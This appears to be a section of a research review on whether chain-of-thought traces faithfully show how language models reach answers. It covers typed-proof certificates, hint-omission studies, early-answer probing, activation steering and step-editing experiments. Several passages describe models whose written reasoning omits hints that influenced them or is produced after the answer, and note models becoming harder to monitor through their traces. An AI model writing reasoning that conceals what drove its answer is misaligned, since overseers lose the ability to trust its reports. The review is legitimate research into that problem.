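Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, makes the strongest claim that a checked trace does show how the model reasoned. Perrier argues that a trace that converts into a well-typed proof has a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness". The argument relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats proofs as programs. If the steps form a program that leads from the numbers in the question to the answer, running it would compute the answer.

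In Perrier's system, GPT-5 writes its solution to a school mathematics problem as a list of operations, each governed by a typed rule:

| Rule | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Extract-Number | text | a number |
| Compute-Add, Compute-Mul | two numbers | a number |
| Therefore | a number | the answer |

Numbers also have units, such as "count" or "usd". Addition requires two numbers with the same unit. Multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and the rules forbid dividing by dollars.

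A program then builds a graph that links each number to the operations that use it and each operation to its result. In one problem, a bush has 6 clusters of 20 raspberries and 67 single ones. The graph leads from 6 and 20 to 120, and from 120 and 67 to the answer, 187. Perrier uses such graphs to decide which solutions to accept, with a relaxed and a strict set of thresholds:

| Requirement | Relaxed gate | Strict gate |
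|---|---|---|
| Operations that satisfy their rule's preconditions | at least 30% | at least 80% |
| Operations with valid units | none | at least 80% |
| A path from the question's numbers to the answer | yes | yes |
| Numeric consistency | no | yes |

Perrier reports these thresholds with the results, but an earlier passage in the paper gives different ones. Under either gate, a certified trace can contain operations that break the rules, so a certificate does not show that the whole trace is well typed.

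### What the types miss

In another of Perrier's problems, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the task is to find the total. The right calculation is 500 − 60 = 440 and 500 + 440 = 940. A model that adds where it should subtract would write 500 + 60 = 560 and 500 + 560 = 1,060. Every number is in dollars, both additions are correct and a path leads to the answer, so this wrong solution meets all the requirements of the strict gate.

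Perrier uses the same problem to show the strict gate rejecting a solution that has the right answer, 940, but labels the 60 as a count. Perrier calls the subtraction semantically invalid, but the 60 in the problem is an amount of money, so only the label was wrong. The unit rules can also reject correctly labelled calculations, such as finding how many $3 tickets someone can buy with $12, because this requires dividing by dollars.

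False arithmetic can also pass the type check. The rule for addition requires two numbers and returns a number, so 6 + 7 = 14 satisfies it. The worked examples in the appendix confirm that the preconditions concern only the inputs. The relaxed gate has no other test that would catch the false sum. The strict gate's "numeric consistency" might involve recalculating each result, but Perrier never defines the term.

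This weakness comes from the simple types, not from the Curry–Howard correspondence itself. In Lean, the proposition 6 + 7 = 14 has no proof, so the type checker would reject any attempt at one. Lean would still accept Joseph's wrong total of 1,060 as the result of two correct additions.

### What the GSM8K results measure

Perrier tested the system on 199 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K, with three attempts per question. The system takes a vote among the attempts that pass a gate and gives no answer if none do. It answered 69.8% of the questions correctly with the relaxed gate and 54.3% with the strict one. Its score was lower with the strict gate because it left 87 questions unanswered. When GPT-5 gave only answers, without typed steps, it got 19.6% right.

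The results for individual attempts show how well the gates separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Gate | Right answers among accepted attempts | Right answers among rejected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 511 of 586 (87.2%) | 251 of 614 (40.9%) |
| Strict | 471 of 514 (91.6%) | 291 of 686 (42.4%) |

A typed structure therefore predicts a correct answer well. But accepted and rejected attempts together were right 762 times out of 1,200, or 63.5%, compared with 19.6% for answers without steps. Most of that gain seems to come from having the model write typed steps, before any gate is applied. Even the attempts that the strict gate rejected were right more than twice as often as the answers without steps.

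In another of Perrier's experiments, however, a vote among all attempts was only 35.7% accurate, which would mean the gate produced most of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with the table. If 63.5% of attempts are right and each question has three, a majority vote must be right on at least 45% of the questions. The number of attempts is also unexplained, since three for each of 199 questions makes 597. An accuracy of 19.6% is also very low for GPT-5 on school arithmetic. Perrier mentions that the model's output was often cut off, but not whether this affected the baseline.

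These figures only compare the answer with an answer key, so they do not test whether the steps caused the answer. GPT-5 could have worked out 187 raspberries internally and then written two operations that produce that number. A model that understands a problem is likely to get both the answer and the structure right, which would explain the correlation even if it did not use the written steps.

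Perrier also compared the typed programs with explanations in ordinary language and found that 81% matched at least half of the operations. But the model wrote both, and Perrier accepts that the traces in the experiments do not necessarily drive the model's computation.

A typed program would be guaranteed to determine the reported answer if the system discarded the model's own answer and reported the result of running the program. We still wouldn't know how the model chose the operations. It could have worked out the answer first, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it wrote programs that only printed an itinerary.

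### Hints that the trace omits

One way to test process faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included an answer suggested by the user and information hidden in metadata. For the 10,276 cases in which the hint influenced the answer, Young measured how often the trace acknowledged the hint.

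The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young followed the design of Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the explanations accompanying their final answers did. A formal check of the final explanation would therefore often examine a text that omits a known influence.

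The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A solver cannot detect that a trace omits a hint the model was given. If the hint suggests the right answer, the model may well write a valid derivation of it. But the omission doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. The hint might lead the model to consider an option first, and the derivation might then determine whether the model chooses it. To find out whether the steps affected the answer, researchers have to look inside the model or change the trace.

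### Answers that form early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a simple classifier to predict a model's final answer from its *activations*, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text, just before the trace began. They tested five small models on four tasks, using questions with two options. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored at least 0.98 on two tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing a trace generally improved the models' accuracy most.

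They then pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. One question was whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible. Without the push, the model stated a true premise and answered correctly. With it, the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. The inference is valid, but the researchers had caused the answer by changing the activations. A solver would accept the step, and only a separate check of the premise could find anything wrong.

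Cox and colleagues kept applying the push throughout the trace, so the experiment does not prove that the models had fixed their answers in advance. Another of their tests suggests that an early answer can still change. On questions about anachronisms, the classifier predicted the final answers almost perfectly, yet replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of the answers in every model. In a reasoning model, the push changed few answers.

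Larger reasoning models also form some answers early, depending on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier that used activations with a language model that read the trace so far. On the fairly easy questions of MMLU, the classifier could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the trace revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at nearly the same rate. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS 120B. Stopping the trace once the classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of a model's trace can therefore be unnecessary on an easy question even though the model needs its written steps for a hard one.

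Developers also report that some recent models have become harder to monitor through their traces. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Changing a step

The most direct way to tell the stepwise model from the skip-step model is to change a step and see whether the answer changes too. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, and the score is the total for the items marked true. If someone changes an item, the rule determines what the new score should be.

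The 12 models' answers often agreed with the structures they had written. On three of the four tasks, though, the share that still agreed after an edit to the structure was about 20 percentage points lower on average. The largest drop was for Qwen3-235B on a task where it had to list the values of a short program's variables and then predict the program's output. Its answer agreed with its own list in 74% of cases, but agreed both before and after the edit in only 16%. The model could still see the program, so it could compute the output without the list.

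A model can sensibly ignore an edit that introduces a mistake. If it sees 8 + 5 where the question implies 7 + 5, it may correct the 8 to 7, and this test would count that as unfaithful. Correction cannot fully explain why models ignored edits, because they generally followed edits that introduced mistakes more often than edits that removed them. However, the edits that removed mistakes applied only to structures the model had got wrong, which may have been the harder cases.

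When a separate program computed the answer from the structure, most of the gaps fell below three points. The model then only had to copy the edited structure into its request to the program, a much easier task. This result supports running a formal representation instead of asking the model to draw the conclusion from it.

A drawback of editing the text is that the model can detect the contradiction. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with changes to the activations. To answer each question, a model had to follow a chain of two to six invented facts and state each result. The researchers replaced the activations for one step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model relied on the step, its final answer should change to the one implied by the substituted result.

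Changing the activations for a step changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when the text was edited. The paper concludes that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the activation method, since even changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew longer. Its answer changed as predicted in 68.4% of cases with two facts and 29.7% with six.

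If the answer stays the same after a step is changed, the result is harder to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely has a meaningful effect, and attributes this to repetition, because a model can recover the information from other steps. To account for such repetition, *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also disturbs the preceding steps when it measures a step's effect. It calls a step "decorative" if changing its numbers hardly affects the answer.

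### Adding an intervention to a formal check

Researchers can combine a formal check with an intervention, because the formal version of a trace predicts what should happen after a change. In the raspberry problem, they could replace 120 with 130 and let the model continue. The formal steps then give 130 + 67 = 197. If the model answers 197, it used the written number. If it answers 187, it either ignored the number or corrected it. Changing the activations instead of the text could help distinguish these two explanations.

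The steps that the conclusion logically depends on, which a solver can identify, may also differ from the steps that interventions show affect the model's answer. If the proof needs a step but changing it never affects the answer, the model may have reached the answer another way. The answer could also stay the same because the trace repeats the information elsewhere, so the test should change every statement of it.

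Internal measurements might detect a mismatch between a trace and the model's reasoning without changing the trace. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds that a model's internal states and its written reasoning develop more similarly in faithful traces, particularly near the end. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao et al. map the computation inside the model and find patterns that predict mistakes. They also corrected some faulty reasoning by changing parts of the computation, which is evidence that those parts helped cause the mistakes. But the patterns differ by type of task, so a detector built for arithmetic may not work for logic.

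Such measurements need interpretation, just as a translation does. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes traces with logically valid steps during which the model's measured commitment to an answer hardly changed. For mathematical derivations, it cautions that the measurement may capture how strongly the model favours a particular answer token and miss what the model has worked out about the solution. Outside researchers usually cannot make these measurements on closed models, because doing so requires access to the activations.
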